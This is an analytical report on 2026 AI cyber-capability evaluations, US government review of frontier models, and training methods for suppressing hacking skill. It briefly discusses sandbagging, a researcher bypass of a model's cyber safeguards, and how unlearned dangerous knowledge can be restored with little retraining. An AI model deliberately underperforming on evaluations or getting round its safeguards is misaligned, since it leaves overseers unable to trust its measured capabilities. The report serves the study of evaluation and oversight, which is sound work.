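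The step counts show some differences that the overall verdict leaves out, and the order of the models changes from one range to the next. On "Doing Life", which no model had finished at that point, Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23 in its best attempt, one further than any other model, but averaged fewer steps than Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. On "Cooling Tower", it averaged more steps than Mythos 5 but fewer than Mythos Preview, the only model that had completed the range.

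The same puzzle had come up in the spring with GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. On the institute's hardest capture-the-flag challenges, which are self-contained hacking exercises, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in two of ten runs and Mythos Preview in three. But on ExploitBench, Mythos Preview built complete exploits for 18 of the 41 flaws under standard conditions, and GPT-5.5 built none. Epoch AI attributes part of the confusion to the first comparisons, which used tests on which both models already scored close to the maximum.

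The wording of a threshold determines which result matters more. The ranges come closest to measuring the automated attacks described in OpenAI's High level. ExploitBench measures part of the skill described in OpenAI's Critical level, but only OSS-Fuzz requires the model to find the flaw itself.

Opus 5 is also well above the shared minimum that Anterola and colleagues proposed for "The Last Ones". A regulator using that rule would treat Opus 5 and Mythos Preview alike, although Anthropic sold Opus 5 to everybody and withheld Mythos Preview. Anterola and colleagues caution that the range does not directly estimate how often real attacks succeed, but they use it because they consider it the best public proxy for the skill that developers' thresholds describe.

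### How quickly the gap closed

Anthropic published the Opus 4.8 system card on 28 May 2026, eight weeks before the Opus 5 card. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, complete exploits rose from 22 to 131 on Firefox and from 2 to 99 on ExploitBench, even without deliberate cyber training.

The jump from 2 to 99 exaggerates the change in underlying skill, for the reason shown in the ten-step example. The average number of flags less than doubled. But an attacker needs the complete exploit, which Opus 4.8 almost always failed to produce and Opus 5 produced about a quarter of the time. A developer that watched only complete exploits would have had little warning from Opus 4.8's score. Flags for partial progress are worth tracking because they give an earlier signal.

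The blogger thezvi concluded in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 was "very clearly closer to Mythos 5's level of capability than to Opus 4.8's". That is right for most of the measures in the table. Opus 5 covered about three quarters of the distance from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 in complete ExploitBench exploits and just over half in complete Firefox exploits. But it covered only about two fifths of the distance on CyScenarioBench and less than a third in complete OSS-Fuzz exploits.

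Models described as not optimised for cyber tasks can differ greatly in cyber skill. Anthropic described Claude Sonnet 5 this way too, and it completed no exploits on ExploitBench and solved only 3.3% of CyScenarioBench. thezvi suspects that model size also matters, and predicted that staying smaller and avoiding cyber training "won't work for long".

Anthropic's next releases support his view. Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, completed exploits in 222 of 410 ExploitBench runs and 245 of 250 Firefox trials, and reached the top score on 17 OSS-Fuzz targets. Claude Opus 5.5 followed three weeks later and, according to Anthropic, matched or exceeded both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on every cyber test in its system card. Just sixty days earlier, in July, Anthropic's general-access Opus model had been much worse at building exploits than Mythos 5, which is itself weaker than Mythos 5.1.

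Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) announced that the model came with the safeguards the company had developed for its most capable models. Anthropic still released it widely, so the case for release by then rested on those safeguards and no longer on a gap in skill.

High scores on these tests do not establish whether a model has reached the most serious level of danger. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy no longer has a cyber category, but the company sorts models into two cyber tiers under a separate framework that it uses to comply with Californian and European law. Models in the lower tier help with known techniques and still need people for large operations, while models in the upper tier run whole operations by themselves and develop new offensive methods.

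Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower tier despite its 98% score on Firefox, because the company had not seen any new offensive capability. It added that the model was getting closer to the upper tier. Most of the tests give the model a known flaw, so a model could score near the maximum without showing whether it can invent a new kind of attack.

### What can push a score up or down

Time and computing power affect every result, and they can help one model more than another. On ExploitGym, thezvi noted, Opus 5 was close to Mythos 5 when both had two hours but fell behind when both had six. Reporting only the two-hour figures would make the models look more alike than they are. Results under a time limit also depend on the speed of a model's servers as well as its skill. Lee and Brumley note that the number of turns different models completed within ExploitGym's two hours varied roughly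 eightfold.

The limit of 100 million tokens on the UK ranges is generous, though models would probably get further with more. UK AISI set a much lower limit of 2.5 million tokens for its capture-the-flag runs, and averaged the scores from five runs for recent models.

More turns would not necessarily have helped on ExploitBench. Lee and Brumley found that the weaker models got stuck with widely varying amounts of their budget left. The same number of turns can also cost different amounts. Each Mythos Preview attempt cost about $204 on average, compared with $51 for GPT-5.5 and $30 for Claude Opus 4.7. An attacker could make about four GPT-5.5 attempts for the price of one with Mythos Preview.

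Prompting can also change a score. In a second version of ExploitBench, the testing software prompts a model to continue if it stops early and to wrap up when it is running out of turns. With this coaching, GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox on 22 flaws instead of 13. Gemini 3.1 Pro's number fell from 16 to 8 because failed connections to its provider ended more of its runs early. Mythos Preview built complete exploits for 16 flaws with coaching and 18 without. In OpenAI's own coding tool, GPT-5.5 completed one exploit that it had missed in the standard setup, at about a fifth of the cost.

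Anthropic tested Opus 5 with Lee and Brumley's software, making small changes such as a longer time limit but building nothing special to raise the score. A skilled attacker who spent weeks on prompts and tools might therefore get more out of Opus 5 than the 99 exploits it produced in this test. Different setups also make it hard to compare companies' results. The security vendor Penligent relays an OpenAI table that gives GPT-5.6 Sol 73.5% on ExploitBench and Mythos 5 78%. Anthropic reports the same 78% for Mythos 5 and 70% for Opus 5, which would put Opus 5 behind GPT-5.6 Sol by 3.5 points, a gap that could easily come from how each company ran the test.

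Results also depend on which version of a model is tested. Mythos Preview first finished "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts, and a newer version under the same name finished it in six. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reported that the newer version was also the first to complete "Cooling Tower". The institute tested Opus 5 before its training was complete, so the model's eight successes came from a version that customers never used.

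A model could also hide its skill by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's monitoring of Opus 5 found no cases of it.

Other features of the tests make models look more dangerous than they would be in practice. The UK ranges have no active defenders, so alarms are logged but nobody responds. The institute also gives the model a goal and a starting point inside the network, and builds in a route between them. A real attacker has to choose a target and break in first, and may lose all access if an administrator notices something odd.

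Another risk with public tests is that models have already read the answers. The ExploitBench flaws have public patches, and at least one has published exploits. But copying can't explain all of the results. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview's exploit for that flaw worked almost every time, while the published ones worked only some of the time. Lee had discussed the same approach privately with the developer of an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex.

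Anthropic also switched its safeguards off for these tests, so the results overstate what an ordinary customer can get. The difference can be large. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, is Mythos 5.1 with classifiers that flag cyber requests, which Opus 4.8 then usually answers, as with Fable 5. The classifiers fired consistently on all the cyber tests, and Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on them.

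Irregular has tried to remove some of the artificial help from its tests. Its *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes FrontierCyber, in which a model faces current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. The model gets a goal that testers can verify, but no hint about where to look or how to attack. Success is better evidence of danger than success against a planted flaw, because the weakness exists in a product people use. Failure is harder to interpret, since nobody knows in advance whether the product has a flaw the model could have found.

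## What draws US government review

Lee and Brumley published how ExploitBench works, so outsiders can debate what its scores mean. In June 2026 the US government ordered its own cyber benchmark and classified it. To predict whether a new coding model will draw official attention, developers have to rely on the text of an executive order, the government's treatment of three models that month, and press reports about a framework the White House has kept private.

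Government review doesn't appear to have a single trigger. The order calls for measuring cyber skill, but the government acted against Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after hearing that researchers had got past a safeguard, and it limited GPT-5.6 Sol through a private request to OpenAI.

### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, and the Federal Register published it three days later as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of the order concerns cyber defence. Agencies must harden their own systems, set up a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate the search for software flaws, and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools.

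Section 3, which covers new models, directs several agencies to build a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities" and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic intelligence, decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

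The same section calls for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies, give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with them to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

The 30 days in the order come before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners, though news reports usually describe them as time before public release. If those partners then have the model to themselves for a few weeks, the public waits longer than 30 days. An earlier draft would have allowed the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

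The final clause of Section 3 provides that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models.

The order also imposes no duties on a developer whose model the NSA director designates as covered. The developer doesn't have to add safeguards, whereas OpenAI's framework requires extra ones when a model reaches one of its thresholds. The developer also faces no penalty under the order for declining to hand the model over.

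The benchmarking clause mentions a model's capabilities but not its safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so on a plain reading they would get the same result, even though Anthropic's classifiers blocked Fable 5's customers from using most of the model's cyber capabilities. A less capable model like Claude Opus 5 would be less likely to draw review under such a test than a stronger model behind a filter.

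The clause against licensing applies only to section 3, so it doesn't limit the powers that other laws give the government. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time that Friday, the company received a government directive. The law firm Spencer Fane describes it as an "is informed" letter from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. Such a letter gives formal notice that an item falls under those controls. From then on, Anthropic needed a licence before it could share either model with any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, and it had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

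Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

Willison's *Statement on the US government directive* reproduces Anthropic's announcement that the directive cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

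Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published at the end of the month, traced the concern to a report by researchers at Amazon. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. Every model the company tested could reproduce the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. If that is right, the reported bypass gave an attacker only what several models already on sale could provide.

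The finding is a good argument against the suspension, but it has two limits. Anthropic ran the tests itself and badly wanted its models back on the market. The tests also covered only what the Amazon researchers had demonstrated, so they could not show whether a better version of the method would give access to the skills that set Fable 5's underlying model apart. An official who knew what Mythos 5 could do had reason to worry about that. Anthropic answered that nobody had yet found a bypass that opened up a wide range of harmful uses.

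Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined Anthropic's safeguards from before and after the suspension. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong. The Commerce Department had ordered the suspension because of the earlier safeguards, so the researchers' view gives Anthropic some support from inside the government, though Anthropic's account is the only source for it.

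On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day with a new classifier aimed at the reported technique. Mythos 5 came back first despite having fewer safeguards, which makes sense for a restriction based on who receives a model. Officials could approve a short list of American organisations much sooner than the whole public.

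Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The word "approve" fits poorly with the government's decision four weeks earlier to rule out a preclearance requirement.

When the controls ended, Anthropic promised to give the government early access to any model that would "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, along with the model's safeguards. It also promised to report serious bypasses quickly and to supply staff and computing power for joint testing.

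Anthropic complained that governments have no agreed standard for when a bypass is bad enough to justify action, and started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The draft rates a bypass by how far it takes someone beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack would still need, and how easily others could find the technique. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would score near the bottom on the first of these. That is unsurprising, because Anthropic was helping to write the scale just after its model had been suspended, but officials had published no scale of their own.

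Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the suspension "entirely arbitrary" because it was not based on formal testing or an agreed threshold. It also raised the possibility that officials acted more quickly because the administration was already on bad terms with Anthropic, which the Defense Department had been fighting since February. Amazon's report and the speed of the response are consistent with a security motive, but without stated grounds, outsiders cannot rule out that the quarrel played a part.

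### The limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 came back for some users, OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners. The company had planned an open launch, but said it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities, and that officials had asked it to start small. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and promised to work towards general availability as fast as possible. Both statements appear in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

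It isn't entirely clear how much say the government had over the list of customers. OpenAI wrote that it had told the government about the partners' participation, whereas Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) described the partners as vetted by the government. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI its approval, and the public release followed on 9 July, thirteen days after the preview began.

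GPT-5.6 Sol did not cross OpenAI's Critical threshold, and it scored slightly below Mythos 5 on ExploitBench in OpenAI's own table. Evidently, a model doesn't have to be the strongest to draw a request from the administration. GPT-5.6 Sol would probably have been the strongest model that ordinary customers could use for cyber work, since Mythos 5 was available only to a few organisations and Fable 5 was still switched off. That may be why officials were concerned, but they didn't publish their reasons.

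### The framework nobody outside has read

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. They finished around the deadline, and on 4 August the White House presented the framework to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

The White House did not plan to publish the framework's text, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, so withholding it was a choice. A White House official defended that choice in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), arguing that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that even the companies in the room couldn't scan or photograph the document, and that people involved were working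 largely from memory.

The definition is publicly known only through people who attended or heard about the briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". In The Wall Street Journal, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) gives a narrower definition, in which the model must be state of the art at cybersecurity and hacking, as measured by benchmarks.

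The two versions would treat some coding models differently. Suppose a company builds the best programming model in the world but deliberately leaves its hacking skill a year behind. Ramkumar's version doesn't cover that model, but the version Axios reported might, because the model has state-of-the-art capabilities of some kind and an official could still see a security risk in it.

People familiar with the plan told Ramkumar that the rules would probably apply to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might not have to take part. They also expected companies and officials to disagree about which models the rules cover.

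The framework excludes open-weight models and, according to Axios, includes a provision that nothing in it should restrict them once released. The Straits Times reported in *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* that the exemption extends to Chinese open-weight models. The exemption may not last, as officials told the companies at the same meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models to the framework, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*.

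Price doesn't seem to be a separate test for exemption. Semafor summarised a Politico report as saying that the plan exempts lower-cost AI software, but the report's headline, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026), ties the exemption to openness. A cheap closed model would usually escape review because it is weaker than the best models.

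Reports are more consistent about how a review would work. Officials want a version as close to launch as possible and would keep it in a high-security environment, with detailed records of who used it. Several parts of the administration would be involved, with no single agency in charge. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) pointed out that the reported limits on employee access seem to cover the developer's own staff, who would otherwise use the unreleased model in their work.

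Officials learn more about the product people will buy when they test a nearly finished model, but by then it is late to change the model itself. A developer that gets bad test results in the final month can tighten a classifier or release the model to fewer customers, whereas removing a skill would mean going back to training.

### A line that moves with the strongest model

"State of the art" describes a model relative to others, and the Center for American Progress likewise describes "frontier" as "a moving relative benchmark". A new model can therefore be more dangerous than one the government restricted a few months earlier and still fall outside the definition, because a stronger model has appeared since.

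Anthropic's ExploitBench results show how fast a model can fall behind. A model as good at building exploits as Opus 5 would have been far ahead of Opus 4.8 in May. By the end of July it would have trailed Mythos 5, and by September it would have had fewer than half as many successes as Mythos 5.1. Even a model equal to Mythos 5, which the government forced off the market in June, would have been well behind the state of the art by September.

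There is a reasonable argument for setting the review threshold relative to models already available. If attackers can already use a stronger model, a weaker one adds little to what they can do, and a government with few testers should have them focus on models that might do something new.

The argument depends on attackers having access to the stronger model. In 2026 they often didn't, because developers restricted their strongest cyber models to approved organisations. The second-best model may then be the most capable one a criminal can get, and a rule aimed at the best would not cover it. In that case, a model should be compared with those that anyone can use, which may have been the government's reasoning when it limited GPT-5.6 Sol.

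Nobody has said publicly whether the framework compares a new model with every existing model or only with those on general sale. The difference matters for Opus 5, which was clearly behind Mythos 5 at building exploits but scored only slightly below GPT-5.6 Sol, its main rival on general sale, on ExploitBench. The choice of test also matters, because the UK's AI Security Institute found Opus 5 about level with Mythos 5 on its ranges. Officials who relied on similar tests could have called Opus 5 state of the art.

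The Center for American Progress's definition of a frontier model includes models that match today's most advanced. Anthropic promised early access for models that materially advance the frontier, which excludes a model that only matches it. According to its published results, Opus 5 did not advance the frontier in offensive cyber skill, so the promise didn't oblige Anthropic to submit it on those grounds, although the company may have done so anyway.

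The order also leaves room for a fixed threshold, which would avoid these problems. It directs the agencies to determine "the threshold", and they could set a score that doesn't change. Only people who have seen both the classified threshold and the framework, which refers to the state of the art, can say how the two fit together.

Outsiders can't check where the line is in either case, because the benchmark and the threshold are secret and the companies that know the framework heard about it in a private briefing. One person familiar with it told Axios that the definition amounts to the government telling developers "you know what I mean". A company can ask officials about its own model, but customers have to take the company's word if it says the model is below the government's line. A smaller company that wasn't at the briefing may not know whom to ask.

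In *The Many Open Questions*, written for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) listed the questions still unsettled on 13 October, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

Some of the secrecy is defensible, because foreign governments can learn from a public benchmark what American officials are looking for, and developers can train models on its questions. Semafor's columnist argued that the real use of the reviews is to give the US government a head start on attack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway. He also suspected there was little to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe.

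These arguments support keeping the test questions secret, but they are weaker reasons for withholding the rules. The government could disclose which kinds of skill count, which models it compares against and how many models it has designated without revealing any tests. According to Nolan, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that favours enforceable rules for AI, argued in a post on X that a rulebook meant to protect the public doesn't work if only tech companies know what is in it.

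### Formal powers and informal pressure

Of the steps the government took that June, only the export-control letter legally compelled a company to do anything, and its legal basis is disputed.

Export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog questions whether this rule covers people who only use a model. It argues that users have at most potential access to answers the model hasn't produced yet, and that the Bureau of Industry and Security has said potential access is not a release.

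The government might instead have put the models on its list of controlled items. But the entry that would have covered model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) was part of a Biden-era rule that the bureau rescinded in May 2025. Anthropic got its models back by working with the government, which left the legal question unresolved.

Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that the administration could not lawfully create a general licensing system unless an existing statute or a new act of Congress authorized it, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. The president may therefore lack the power to impose mandatory licensing even without the clause in the order that rules it out.

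OpenAI could in principle have refused the government's request, but the request came two weeks after the government had shut down a rival's newest models with an hour and a half's notice. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, sees the earlier action as an implicit threat to every later release and concludes that the result is de facto licensing.

OpenAI never said it complied out of fear, and a company might agree to a short delay because it shared the concern or wanted good relations with officials. Other evidence of pressure is more direct. Industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping the voluntary review would be risky, especially if somebody later found a safety problem. Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reports that Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House task force on AI, has said the administration would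 probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate".

Objections have come from people who rarely agree about regulation. The libertarian Cato Institute worries that a government with no published thresholds could punish a company for its model's opinions and cite security as the reason. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, said the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime" in private, as Nolan reported. The Center for American Progress says a president could favour a company in which his family had invested.

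None of them has shown that such abuse happened in the cyber reviews. The Center even accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to give the president temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review.

The administration responds that formal rules would be worse. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told The Straits Times that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be "obsolete 48 hours" after completing its process. He has a point about speed, since Anthropic's best exploit scores changed so much between July and September. But a law can set who decides, on what grounds and with what right of appeal, while allowing the test scores to be updated. In The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*, Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, complained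 that the country still lacks "a statutory, predictable process". He added that a voluntary scheme for closed models alone "concentrates the uncertainty" on a few companies.

A model that is clearly behind the best at hacking is less likely to meet the reported definition, and officials have less to fear if someone gets past its safeguards. But according to Anthropic, much weaker models could match the demonstration that started the Fable 5 episode, so even a model with modest skill could provoke an alarmed reaction.

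The European Union has a published statute, the AI Act, which requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators, as Axios notes. The Act as adopted in 2024 also lets the European Commission evaluate these models and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall one, with fines for failing to comply. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than a set amount of computation. If a developer removes hacking skill from a very large model, the model may therefore fall outside the reported American definition while the developer still has European duties, including assessing and reducing any remaining serious risks.

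### Changes up to December

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and in October, when Conner wrote. By then the Hugging Face break-in had exposed a gap in the framework. According to Axios, the final version that companies saw in August had no process for publicly reporting incidents caused by unreleased models.

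On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on internal controls and audits. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) advised that such commitments can come to shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign.

An executive order issued the same day directed agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". It places no requirements on companies, but it called for a proposed legal definition of the new term by late November. Congress could change the reach of existing AI laws by adopting that definition.

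Officials met the signatories again on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. These milestones concern how a company supervises its models, including whether those models get into computer systems in unexpected ways. None of the milestones CNA listed sets a level of cyber capability at which a company must hold a model back.

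Congress may still pass a law. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, which she had introduced with Republican Jay Obernolte. Nolan reports that she argued in August that AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her new version would expand incident reporting and override only less strict state AI laws. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by the start of December.

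## Keeping cyber skill down in training

When a coding model is worse at hacking than the best models, it is usually because it is weaker at everything. But Anthropic released three strong coding models between April and July 2026, and reported that it had tried to reduce the cyber skill of Claude Opus 4.7 and had avoided training Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 on cyber tasks.

Reducing a skill is much harder than declining to teach it. Anthropic declined to teach Opus 5 to attack software, but its own test results show that the model still got much better at it. Anthropic has published no evidence that it managed to reduce the skill.

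### Anthropic's statements about its Opus models

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April, nine days after withholding Claude Mythos Preview. Its announcement mentioned in brackets that the company had experimented during training with reducing the model's cyber skills "differentially", meaning without lowering its other abilities. The announcement gave no method or results. In *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’*, the journalist Bathgate could not remember a developer trying to weaken one of its own leading models before.

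A fair test of the experiment would compare Opus 4.7 with a copy trained the same way but without the reduction. Without that comparison, the evidence is indirect. Opus 4.7 was a notable improvement on Opus 4.6 at software engineering, yet it completed only three exploits in 250 trials of the Firefox test. Opus 4.6 had completed two in several hundred attempts at an earlier version of the test. These results are roughly what a successful reduction would produce, but they would look the same if both models were too weak to finish an exploit.

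Anthropic described a different approach for the next two models. In July, it announced in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that it had "intentionally avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks", as it had with Opus 4.8. In the system card, Anthropic made the slightly weaker claim that it "did not deliberately train" Opus 5 on such tasks, which would still be true if the programming exercises had accidentally included a few cyber tasks.

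Anthropic's wording covers cyber tasks in general, so Opus 5 presumably got no special practice at either attack or defence. Some readers took the claim more narrowly. SecurityWeek wrote that Anthropic had avoided training the model on offensive cyber tasks, and Willison wrote that it had not trained the model to exploit flaws.

It is unclear whether Anthropic also left cyber tasks out of training for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reported that Opus 5.5 solved 67.6% of CyScenarioBench with its safeguards off. That is twice Opus 5's score, although Opus 5.5 was tested on ten challenges and Opus 5 on nine. Either leaving out cyber tasks no longer kept the model's cyber skill down, or Anthropic dropped the practice within two months.

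### Leaving cyber tasks out

Anthropic doesn't say which training stage it meant, but the word "tasks" suggests reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. A cyber exercise might give the model a flawed program and reward it for retrieving a secret file. Leaving such exercises out takes little effort, because the developer only has to choose different ones.

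The omission doesn't change the text Anthropic trained Opus 5 on, which came from public web pages, public and private datasets, and other models. The card's short account of data cleaning mentions removing duplicates and classifying documents, but not removing material about attacks. Opus 5 may therefore have been trained on a great deal of text about exploits without practising any.

The model probably practised most of the component skills, too. Suppose an ordinary debugging exercise used the photo-sharing program that crashes on long captions. Training would reward the model for tracing the crash to the missing length check, working out which part of memory the caption overwrites, and trying again after a failed repair. An attacker needs all of those abilities. The exercise would leave out only the last part of an attack, shaping the overflow to do something useful for the attacker.

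That fits Opus 5's results, since it nearly matched Claude Mythos 5 at finding flaws but fell behind in completing exploits. The omission may not explain the gap, though, because Anthropic wrote in April that it had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview for its cyber abilities either. If neither model got such training, the lack of it can't explain why Mythos Preview was so much better at exploits than the Opus models of that spring.

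Mythos 5, the later model, may have had cyber training, but Anthropic reported that it scored only modestly higher than Mythos Preview on skills like exploit development. Mythos Preview therefore already had most of Mythos 5's skill in these areas.

Size could also explain Opus 5's weaker exploits. While thezvi suspects that size matters, he attributes the weakness partly to the missing cyber training. Outsiders can't separate the two causes. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic has not disclosed Opus 5's size and has disclosed little about its training apart from the missing cyber tasks. Measuring the effect of leaving out those tasks would require two otherwise identical models, one trained with them and one without.

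Leaving the tasks out did no obvious harm to Opus 5's programming ability. Anthropic reported that Opus 5 beat every other model on Frontier-Bench, a test that includes difficult software engineering, and more than doubled Opus 4.8's score. It might have done even better with cyber exercises, which also teach persistence and close reading of code, but nobody outside Anthropic can check that.

### Filtering what a model reads

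Pretraining comes before reinforcement learning and teaches a model to predict the next piece of text across a large collection of documents. Before it starts, a developer can use a classifier to remove documents that teach people how to attack computers. Moonshot AI reported removing cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The best-known controlled experiment concerns biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models lacked the dangerous knowledge and did no worse on unrelated abilities. When the researchers then trained them on the kind of text they had removed, the models substantially resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times what existing safeguards added after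 training could withstand.

The experiment also found a weakness. A filtered model could still use dangerous information if somebody included it in the prompt.

This weakness probably matters more in cybersecurity than in biology. In many attacks the important information is the target's own code, which the attacker can give to the model, as ExploitBench does. A model that had never read about a flaw could still work out what to do from that code if it was good enough at reading code.

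It is also harder to decide what to remove than in biology. A programmer rarely needs to know how to grow a pathogen, but often needs to know why an unchecked length is dangerous. Bug reports, patch notes and manuals on memory management are useful to both attackers and defenders. A filter broad enough to remove most of what attackers learn from would also make the model worse at writing secure code. The biology result is good evidence that filtering can remove specialised facts with little downside, but weaker evidence that it could remove exploit development from a strong programming model.

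Filtering mistakes are also expensive to correct. If a developer finds after pretraining that the filter missed something, the developer has to repeat pretraining, which is the longest stage of training, or turn to another method.

### Removing the skill afterwards

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it performs badly on one subject and normally on others. Li, Pan and colleagues tried this in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which uses multiple-choice questions to test for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Their method scrambles the model's internal signals on hazardous text and keeps them steady on ordinary text.

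The method cut a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the cyber questions from 44% to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while lowering its score on a broad test of general knowledge by about one point. But the model also lost ordinary knowledge of computer security, which a company selling a programming model would want to keep.

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Łucki, Wei and colleagues took models treated with this method and trained them on just ten examples unrelated to the removed subject. The models regained most of the dangerous ability, so the method had evidently made the knowledge hard to reach without deleting it.

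The ease of restoring unlearned cyber skill matters less with a closed model than with an open-weight one, because customers usually can't retrain a closed model freely. But the developer keeps training its own model. If ten unrelated examples can undo unlearning, a long course of programming exercises might too, and the developer would have to repeat the cyber tests after every later stage of training.

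These experiments measured what small models could recall. Building an exploit means reasoning about unfamiliar code for hours, which depends mostly on programming skill. A model might keep that skill while failing every question about hacking terms, so a low score on a multiple-choice test wouldn't show that it had lost the ability to attack software.

### Releasing a smaller model

A developer can also sell a less capable model without changing how it is trained. Anthropic sells its Sonnet models as a tier below Opus. It doesn't publish model sizes, but outsiders generally assume the Sonnet models are smaller. In June, Anthropic described Claude Sonnet 5 as better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 at acting independently, though it did not advance the company's capability frontier.

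Sonnet 5 improved only a little at building exploits. On ExploitBench it averaged 4.18 flags out of 16, compared with 3.17 for Sonnet 4.6, and it never completed an exploit. It is the clearest case of a recent Claude model staying far below the Mythos models in this skill. But a smaller model is usually also weaker at difficult programming, so buyers get less of the ability they want.

The advantage may not last long, because each generation of small models tends to catch up with larger ones from one or two generations earlier. ETV Bharat reported that by October, Anthropic counted Sonnet 5.5 among its most capable models and offered vetted security professionals a version with safeguards designed for defensive work. This suggests the company no longer considered its Sonnet models too weak to do harm.

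### How closely coding and cyber skill move together

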